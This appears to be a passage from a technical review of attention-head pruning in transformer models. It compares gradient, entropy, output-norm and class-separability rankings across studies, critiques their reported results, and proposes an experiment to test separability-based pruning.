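Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied the gradient score to OPT-66B, whose 4,608 heads hold 21.7 billion of its 66 billion weights. They scored the heads separately for each of 14 tasks, such as commonsense questions and reading comprehension, and masked them in steps of 10%. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were masked. Deleting that many would remove about 15 billion weights, or 23% of the model.

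The figure is an average, and each task used its own ranking. Bansal and colleagues also pruned heads for one task using another task's ranking. With no examples in the prompt, pruning up to 50% of heads barely affected accuracy on three tasks, whichever ranking they used. At 70%, the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, sharply reduced accuracy on COPA, which asks about causes and effects, and on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The drop was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five.

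The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of COPA's top 30% and 76% of Winogrande's. Bansal and colleagues emphasise this overlap as a sign that the tasks share important heads. But pruning 70% of heads by the ReCoRD ranking keeps only its top 30%, so COPA lost about 400 heads from its own top group and Winogrande about 330, which was evidently enough to do serious damage.

The rank correlation between ReCoRD and either task was only 0.13, which suggests much less overlap. Two rankings that share 71% of their top 30% and are otherwise randomly ordered have a correlation of about 0.37. The correlation over the whole list is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a model is pruned for one task using another task's ranking, and the overlap at the intended cut-off is more informative.

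A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks transferred better. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions not included in the average, it came within one or two points of the ranking computed from MathQA itself. It did less well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On ReCoRD at 70%, the average ranking beat the one computed from ReCoRD alone, which suggests that scores from a single task are noisy.

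Bansal and colleagues suggest that so many heads were dispensable because large models of the time may have been undertrained. If so, the 70% figure should not apply to current models, which are trained on far more text relative to their size.

### Adding entropy to the gradient

The gradient score depends on a head's output but not directly on where the head attends. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) describes cases in which this goes wrong. When pruning BERT for sentiment classification, the score removed heads that attended strongly to words expressing sentiment and kept heads that attended to uninformative ones. The paper's remedy is to add the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over tokens:

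$$A_h=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij},\qquad \text{HIES}_h=\alpha\,\hat I_h+(1-\alpha)(1-\hat A_h).$$

Entropy is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. The hats mean that both quantities are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Heads with a large gradient or concentrated attention are pruned last.

| Heads pruned | Random | Gradient | Gradient and entropy |
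|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

*Average score of BERT-base on eight language tasks. The unpruned model scores 86.8.*

The largest reported improvement, 15.2%, comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, with half the heads removed. The average gain at that pruning level is 1.9 points. The paper also tunes $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, and values close to 1 nearly reproduce the gradient score, so the combined score has a built-in advantage over the gradient score alone.

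The gains were larger in ViT-Large, an image classifier. With 30% of heads pruned, average accuracy on two image datasets was 47.7% with entropy and 12.8% without. Both methods kept accuracy at about 88% with 10% of heads pruned, so neither model would be of much use at 30%. In LLaMA-2-7B, adding entropy improved average accuracy over five tasks by up to 10.5% relative to the gradient alone.

### Scoring the heads again after each removal

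A score computed once may be out of date after the first few deletions, since a backup head matters more once its partner is gone. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, therefore delete one head at a time and recompute every score before choosing the next. Their score multiplies three gradient norms:

$$S_h=\prod_{M\in\{Q,K,V\}}\mathbb E_x\Big\lVert\nabla_{W_M^h}\lVert F(x)\rVert\Big\rVert.$$

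$F(x)$ is the vector of the model's output scores, so $S_h$ measures how strongly the head's weights affect the size of that vector, not whether they make the answer more accurate. Guo and Sheridan note that one could use the task's loss instead.

They really do delete the heads, and they publish weight counts before and after, from which one can work out how many heads went.

| Model and task | Heads deleted | Accuracy | Reduction in size |
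|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.8% → 90.1% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% → 86.4% | 18.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.7% → 91.0% | 7.4% |
| ALBERT, natural-language inference | 3 of 12 | 84.5% → 77.8% | 5.1% |

BERT's error rate tripled, from 3.2% to 9.9%, and XLM-RoBERTa's rose from 0.3% to 9.0%, though Guo and Sheridan call the losses modest. Only RoBERTa performed well after pruning. XLM-RoBERTa also shrank very little for the number of heads it lost, because more than two thirds of its weights are in its multilingual vocabulary. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so deleting one stored head removes it from every layer.

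The method did better than random pruning and than ranking by attention entropy. Guo and Sheridan did not compare it with Michel and colleagues' score, or with their own score computed only once, so their results don't show how much the recomputation helped. It certainly takes more compute, since deleting 512 heads from Llama 3.1 8B this way would require computing gradients 512 times.

### Heads that do nothing on a given text

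Some heads put most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. Earlier work identified inactive heads by this attention pattern. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with 11 other measures. The best for most models was the average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer:

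$$s_h=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i\lVert z_i^h\rVert}{\frac1H\sum_{g}\frac1N\sum_i\lVert z_i^g\rVert}.$$

The researchers set the output of every head scoring below a threshold to zero and tested 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On average, they could switch off 12.2% of heads while staying within 1% of the original accuracy, compared with 4.6% when they chose heads by attention to the first token. The share was 17.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best measure for each model using results from the same benchmark.

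The set of switched-off heads changes with every input, so this is not permanent pruning. A head that is inactive on one question may be needed for the next, so its weights have to stay in the model. The share of heads that are inactive on every input could be much smaller than 12%.

The length of $z$ also depends on the arbitrary coordinates of a head's output. Measuring the length of $W_O^hz$ instead would avoid this.

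### How much Llama 3 and Mistral can lose

Dewage and colleagues score heads without using any data. They measure the length of every row in a layer's query, key and value matrices, and of every column in its output projection. Only rows or columns that exceed the matrix's average length by more than two standard deviations add to a head's score, so heads without such outliers score zero and are pruned first. The paper compares this score with several that need data, including a gradient score that multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the absolute values over the head.

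| Model | Score | 12.5% pruned | 25% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Weight outliers | 20.4 | 41.4 | 7,227 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradient | 93.6 | 13.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Weight outliers | 22.5 | 121.0 | 1,072 |
| OPT-6.7B | Gradient | 28.5 | – | – |
| OPT-6.7B | Weight outliers | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |

*Perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining. Lower is better, and a dash marks a missing result.*

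A perplexity of 48 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely ones. For Llama 3 8B, increasing the share of heads pruned from 12.5% to 50% more than quadrupled perplexity, even with the better ranking score. Saving 7% or 8% of the weights this way is not worth the increase in perplexity unless retraining can reverse it.

The results differ from those for OPT-66B partly because they were measured differently. Bansal and colleagues mostly used tasks with a few possible answers, where the model can become much less certain and still choose correctly. They also fitted a separate ranking of heads to each task, while perplexity measures how well the model predicts every word.

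Strangely, pruning 12.5% of Mistral 7B's heads by gradient score gave a perplexity of 93.6, but pruning 25% gave 13.3. The larger set contains the smaller one, so removing the additional heads must have undone most of the damage. Perhaps some of them produced harmful outputs after the first heads were removed. The experiment used one random seed and 32 calibration texts, so it would be worth repeating with other texts. The outlier score is also sensitive to its settings, since raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations lowered Llama 3's perplexity at 50% pruning from 7,227 to 283.

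### Removing a head can improve a task

Michel and colleagues found eight encoder heads whose removal made a significant difference to translation quality, and for four of them the translations improved. Removing a head can also improve newer models. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*) masked heads one at a time in four layers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and tested each version on 500 competition problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head from layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Removing one particular head from the first layer brought accuracy close to zero.

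Part of the 16% is probably luck, because it is the best result from dozens of heads on one of seven subjects, which average about 70 problems each. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a system that chooses which head to remove for each question. It solved more new problems than ordinary repeated sampling at nearly every number of attempts, so some of the benefit is real. But this system also needs all the heads in memory.

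Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested LongChat-7B on finding a number in a long text, and found that removing single heads raised or lowered accuracy by around 20% or more. The effects were similar for medium and long texts, so luck is a less likely explanation. Scaling the harmful heads down by a tenth, instead of deleting them, raised accuracy on texts of 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%.

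The gradient score takes the absolute value of the derivative, so a head that reliably makes the loss worse gets a high score and stays in the model. Averaging the derivative with its sign would identify such heads, but a head that helps on half the texts and hurts on the other half would then look useless. Reporting both averages would distinguish the two cases.

### How much retraining repairs

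Boya and colleagues trained a four-layer classifier with 32 heads per layer to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, then cut it to 10 heads per layer. They kept the heads that raised the validation loss most when masked.

| Model | Accuracy over ten seeds |
|---|---|
| 32 heads per layer | 81.95% ± 0.33 |
| Cut to 10, no retraining | 71.69% ± 7.04 |
| Cut to 10, then retrained | 81.50% ± 0.37 |
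| 10 heads from the start | 82.13% ± 0.42 |

*The second number is the standard deviation.*

Before retraining, results had a standard deviation of 7 points, so the same procedure can leave one model almost intact and another not far above the 50% or so expected from guessing. A result from a single seed without retraining is therefore weak evidence about the score used to choose the heads. Up to five rounds of retraining removed nearly all of the difference, so comparisons after retraining may also hide real differences between scores. Pruning removed 69% of the attention weights but only 13% of the whole model.

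In this experiment, pruning had no advantage over training a small model directly. Voita and colleagues found that pruning did better in translation. Their pruned English–Russian model, with 8 encoder heads, 13 decoder heads and 15 heads linking the two, scored 29.06 BLEU, while a model trained from scratch with the same heads scored 28.56. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, training from scratch is rarely an option, so the practical comparison is between the pruned model and a smaller one that someone has already trained.

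## Whether separability rankings can guide pruning

Pruning by separability would mean ranking a model's heads by their separability scores for one task, then deleting the lowest-scoring heads until the target share of the attention weights is gone, with optional retraining afterwards. No published study appears to have tested this procedure by itself on a transformer's attention heads. The closest test is on image networks, and one recent method for transformers uses class separation for a different purpose.

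### The closest test

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. In *Rethinking Class-Discrimination Based CNN Channel Pruning*, Liu, Wentzlaff and Kung (2020) used several scores to measure how well each channel separated the image classes, then removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% from every layer of two networks. Pruning by these scores beat random pruning at nearly every level, both before and after retraining. Every layer lost the same share, so the advantage can't come from choosing which layers to prune.

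Their best score compares one class, $P$, with all the others, $Q$. In its basic form, for a single number per example with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each group, it is equivalent to

$$\text{SD}=\frac12\left(r-\frac1r\right)^2+\frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\,(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2)},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}.$$

The term with the means resembles Fisher's criterion. The first term is higher for classes that differ in spread, even if their means are equal and a linear probe's AUROC would be only 0.5. With 30% of channels removed and no retraining, pruning with this score did 8 points better than pruning with another leading separability score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

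This is evidence for the rule, but the networks had learned to separate the same classes that Liu and colleagues used for scoring. A language model learns to predict words, and a label such as true or false may have little to do with most of its predictions. A BERT model fine-tuned for one classification task is more like those networks.

### How much compute the rule would save

A separability ranking needs one forward pass per example. A gradient score also needs a backward pass, which brings the total compute to about three times as much and uses more memory. But other scores avoid gradients too. The weight-outlier score of Dewage and colleagues needs no data, and one score they compare it with needs only forward passes, since it multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input.

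Scoring also takes a small share of the total time if retraining follows. *CoSeP* (Levin and Singer, 2025) prunes convolutional networks using class separation. For ResNet-50, measuring separation and grouping the channels took 18.6 minutes, while retraining took 98.2 minutes. A faster score would therefore help most without retraining, which is also when a poor choice of heads does the most harm.

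### Low-scoring heads that others depend on

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, probes for correct answers stayed near chance in the first 11 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers. Deleting the lowest-scoring third of all heads could therefore remove most of the attention from those layers, leaving few ways for information to move between tokens until layer 12. The later heads that score well would then receive very different inputs. Huang's ablations of GPT-2 small also suggest that deleting early heads would be harmful, since four of the five most needed heads were in the first two layers.

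Deleting the same share of heads from every layer, as Liu and colleagues did, would prevent the worst of this, but within a layer it would still remove heads that are useful for reasons unrelated to the label.

In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) used training to select which heads to keep in DINOv2, an image encoder. They learned a score for each head while training the rest of the network to work with fewer heads. The heads kept most often differed in their roles. Some mainly tracked position in the image, some picked out objects or their parts, and some, which Książek and colleagues call router heads, had attention patterns dominated by a few isolated patches.

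A head that tracks position probably helps little in telling whether a picture shows an ostrich, so pruning by separability might well remove it. But the study didn't measure separability, so its results don't show that the surviving heads would have scored poorly.

The study also compared learned selection with two simpler methods.

| Heads kept | Random | Largest outputs | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
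| 24 of 72 (smaller model) | 71.0 | 70.6 | 77.1 |
| 24 of 144 (larger model) | 72.7 | 74.9 | 80.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, after training the remaining parts of the network.*

Better sets of heads clearly existed, but ranking heads by output size hardly helped to find them. Ranking by separability might do better because it uses labels. But even a reasonable score computed from forward passes may do no better than chance, so any test of pruning by separability needs a random baseline.

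*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) is slightly more encouraging. It ranked the heads of a small GPT by "structural confidence", another score that uses no gradients. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads first left the model producing more legal game moves than pruning the highest-scoring heads first. This is a weak test, because a ranking can beat its own reverse without beating the gradient score.

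### Duplicates, generated text and other tasks

Because the ranking ignores duplicates, a pruned model might keep several copies of one signal and lose another altogether. Levin and Singer designed their method to avoid this. They describe each channel by how well it separates every pair of classes, group channels with similar profiles, and keep the channel with the largest weights in each group.

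Their method was 1.9 to 2.4 points more accurate than randomly removing the same share of channels from each layer. It's unclear what this comparison shows, because the paper elsewhere reports the same accuracies for picking one random channel from each group. If that was the actual control, the gap came from preferring large weights within groups, not from the grouping. The paper also doesn't compare the method with simply keeping the channels that separate the classes best, so we don't know how much ignoring duplicates would reduce accuracy.

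Text generation presents another difficulty because it has no single label to separate. The next token could serve as the label, but Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens. Narrower labels, such as tense or topic, would each produce a different ranking. A gradient score needs only a loss, which every generation task has. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) ranked heads by a gradient score in a model that summarises dialogues. Removing the lowest-ranked heads without retraining lowered a measure of word overlap with human summaries by 0.5%, while removing the highest-ranked heads lowered it by 2.7%.

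Pruning for one task can also damage others, as Bansal and colleagues found with gradient rankings. Whole heads may be too coarse a unit to prevent this. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) tried to damage models on one kind of text while sparing another, using computer code and a general text collection. Removing individual entries of the head outputs made the two accuracy losses differ by 35 to 38 percentage points, while removing whole heads made them differ by only 15 to 19 points.

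This objection matters less for a model used for only one classification task, but even such a model may need to do more than classify accurately. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) ranks heads by their contribution to accuracy, to recognising inputs unlike the training data, or to both. A head that doesn't help to separate the known classes could still help the model recognise unfamiliar inputs.

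### Complementary Attention Head Pruning

The closest work on transformers, *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026), adapts Levin and Singer's approach into a six-step method.

1. Record every head's attention weights on labelled texts, cut off the padding and resize each map to a fixed grid. The grid is 32 × 32 for SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, and 48 × 48 for MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.
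2. For each cell of the grid, calculate the mean and variance of the attention weight within each class.
3. For each cell and each pair of classes, calculate the Jeffries–Matusita distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap.
4. Compress the resulting profiles to a few dimensions and cluster the heads. An automatic rule chooses the number of clusters by looking for the point where adding more brings little improvement.
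5. In each cluster, keep the head with the largest gradient score, calculated as Michel and colleagues do. If a layer would lose all its heads, keep its best one.
6. Delete the other heads and retrain the model for three epochs.

For two Gaussian classes, the distance in step 3 is

$$\text{JM}=2\left(1-e^{-\mathcal B}\right),\qquad \mathcal B=\frac14\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

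Livertovsky and colleagues print the factor as 1/8 instead of the standard 1/4. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones that don't overlap. Like Liu and colleagues' score, it also responds to differences in spread, so two classes with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 have a distance of 0.45.

SST-5 has ten pairs of classes, so each head's profile contains 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 distances. The method uses these profiles only to decide which heads are similar, so a head gets no priority for having attention maps that differ greatly between classes. If a group of heads had distances near zero throughout, they would probably form their own cluster and the method would keep one of them, whereas a separability ranking would delete them all. The method's success therefore supports using class separation to measure diversity among heads, but not to rank them.

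The profiles also come from attention weights rather than head outputs, so two heads that attend to the same tokens but extract different information from them would have identical profiles.

| Model and task | Unpruned | Heads kept | Complementary pruning | Joint training | Attribution, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 53.6 | 47.9% | 52.7 | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 53.6 | 18.1% | 51.0 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
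| BERT-large, SST-5 | 56.8 | 47.0% | 55.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 56.8 | 15.3% | 53.3 | 52.2 | 31.0 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.2 | 47.2% | 83.0 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.2 | 19.4% | 81.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.5 | 45.7% | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.5 | 14.8% | 84.0 | 84.5 | 48.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Joint training learns the weights and the choice of heads together. Attribution is the gradient-based method from* Self-Attention Attribution.

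Keeping 18.1% of BERT-base's heads means deleting 118 of 144, which would remove about 21% of the model's weights. Accuracy on SST-5 fell by 2.6 points.

The largest gaps in the table are against the attribution method, which got no retraining after pruning, so that comparison is uneven. Compared with joint training, separability ranking ranges from 2.6 points better to half a point worse. The paper has no comparison with randomly chosen heads given the same retraining, or with heads chosen by gradient score alone, so the results don't show how much the clustering contributed.

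The lists of selected heads suggest that the separability ranking may have contributed little at moderate pruning levels. In one run on BERT-base with 69 heads left, complementary pruning and joint training shared 36 heads, while two random sets of 69 would share about 33. The average accuracies at that level were 52.7% and 51.0%, so two nearly unrelated sets of heads worked about equally well after retraining. With 26 heads left, the methods shared 11, compared with about five expected by chance.

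### Training the model to concentrate class separation

Ranking units individually works poorly if the class signal is spread across many of them. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) argues that class separation should be measured at the last hidden layer, directly before the decision, and traced back from there to earlier units. This argument counts against scoring each attention head by the separability of its own output.

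Tian, Arbel and Clark (2021), in *Grow-Push-Prune*, go further and change the network before pruning it. Let $\Sigma_w$ describe how the last hidden layer's neurons vary within classes, and $\Sigma_b$ how the class means vary. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w^{-1}\Sigma_b$ are the directions that best separate the classes. Usually each direction involves many neurons, so deleting one neuron damages several directions at once. Tian and colleagues add a penalty during training,

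$$\ell_{\text{align}}=\sum_{j\neq k}\left|\left(\Sigma_w^{-1}\Sigma_b\right)_{jk}\right|,$$

which pushes the matrix towards a diagonal form. Each direction then coincides with a single neuron, and the diagonal entry $(\Sigma_w^{-1}\Sigma_b)_{jj}$ measures how much separation would be lost with neuron $j$. Other penalties increase the separation between classes and reduce correlations between neurons.

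On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this worked better than applying the older method to an ordinary trained network. The difference was clearest at high pruning rates, probably because retraining let the network rebuild what it had lost at low rates. On ImageNet, the pruned network kept about the same accuracy with roughly 70% of its weights removed.

*Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (Lan, Choi and Tian, 2025) extended the approach to networks that locate objects in pictures. Pruning cut one detector from 32.3 million to 9.7 million weights and made it run 30% faster on a graphics processor. Its accuracy score rose from 89.7 to 90.4, mostly because of extra training, which had raised it to 90.3 before any pruning.

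Lan and colleagues also tested whether class separation was a better basis for pruning than the ordinary loss. With 20% of the weights removed from another detector, tracing importance back from the separating directions gave a score of 92.6, compared with 92.3 when tracing it back from the detection loss. Both versions used the same specially trained network, so most of the benefit again came from that training rather than from the choice of ranking.

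One could train a transformer to concentrate class separation in a few heads in the same way, though Lan and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Such training would need gradients through the whole model, which would mean losing the main practical advantage of a separability ranking.

### Stopping after the last selected head

If the only goal is a classifier built on selected heads, stopping the model after the last selected head is an easier way to save compute than pruning, because nothing after that head affects the classifier's inputs.

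Suppose a classifier uses 20 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and the latest of them is in layer 20. Each layer has 218 million weights. The classifier needs 19 full layers, the query, key and value matrices of layer 20, and the table that turns tokens into vectors:

$$19\times218.1+25.2+525.3\approx4{,}695\text{ million weights}.$$

This saves 42% of the full model's weights and about 40% of the compute for reading a text, and the classifier's accuracy would be exactly the same as with the full model. Deleting half the model's query heads saves at most 8.4% of the weights. These figures are calculated from the weight counts, not from measured times.

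Stopping early also avoids removing low-scoring heads that feed high-scoring ones, because it keeps every head in the earlier layers. However, the compute saved depends on the deepest selected head. If that head is in layer 31, stopping early saves almost nothing, so it makes sense to set a maximum depth when choosing heads and measure how much accuracy this loses on validation data. Stopping early also saves nothing when the model has to run in full anyway. Gulati and Wunder's detector could stop early when checking a finished solution, but the model still needs all its layers to write the solution.

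*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) studied dropping whole layers from image models, a related form of compression. Across 12 datasets, refitting the final classifier made the models much more robust to the loss of layers. Dropping a middle layer changes the input to every later layer, unlike stopping early, which changes nothing that the classifier uses.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

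A decisive test would prune the same models by several rankings. At each pruning level, such as 10%, 25% or 50% of the attention weights, every ranking would remove the same number of weights. BERT-base would be a good starting point, followed by a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the test should prune whole key-value groups and score each one with a probe on the concatenated outputs of its four query heads.

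The test needs at least these rankings:

- separability across the whole model
- separability within each layer, with every layer losing the same share
- the gradient score
- random heads from the whole model
- random heads that match the separability ranking's number of deletions in each layer
- separability in reverse, deleting the highest-scoring heads first

Michel and colleagues' score is the natural choice for the gradient ranking. Guo and Sheridan also test the reverse order, to check that their score measures something the model depends on.

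The tasks should include one with an easy label, one with an abstract label and at least one that requires the model to write text. The final test must not use any of the examples used to score the heads. Pruning should count as successful if the model's own answers stay accurate. Training a new probe on the remaining heads would favour the separability ranking, because that ranking keeps the heads on which probes do best.

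Each pruned model needs testing both without retraining and after the same amount of it. Without retraining, many repetitions are necessary. Boya and colleagues' results had a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds. With ten independent runs per ranking, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about

$$7.04\times\sqrt{2/10}\approx3.1\text{ points},$$

so gaps below about 6 points could easily be luck. After retraining, the standard deviation was 0.37, and a gap of a third of a point would be detectable. Pruning the same trained models by every ranking would reduce the noise further.

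| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Separability beats random heads from the same layers on most tasks | The order of heads within a layer helps to predict what the model needs |
| It beats random heads from the whole model, but not from the same layers | The ranking has only found layers that the model can spare |
| It comes close to the gradient score without retraining | The rule is worth using where gradients are impractical |
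| Deleting the highest-scoring heads first does no more damage | The rule has failed |
| All rankings, including random, are equally good after retraining | The choice of ranking hardly matters to anyone who can retrain |

How widely the rule could apply would depend on how much pruning harms performance on other tasks. Measuring perplexity on general text and accuracy on those tasks would show whether the pruned model still works as a language model or only as a classifier for one label. A ranking that works on its own task but ruins performance on the others could still be useful for a single-purpose model, though it should then be compared with stopping early.

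Speed has to be measured on models whose heads have actually been removed, both for single texts and for large batches, because operation counts can be misleading. Levin and Singer cut the arithmetic in ResNet-50 by a factor of 2.3, but the network ran only 6% faster in batches and 8% faster on single images.

The first stage would take about nine hours for SST-5. Livertovsky and colleagues needed about three minutes to prune and retrain BERT-base for that task on two graphics processors, and six rankings at three pruning levels with ten seeds make 180 runs.
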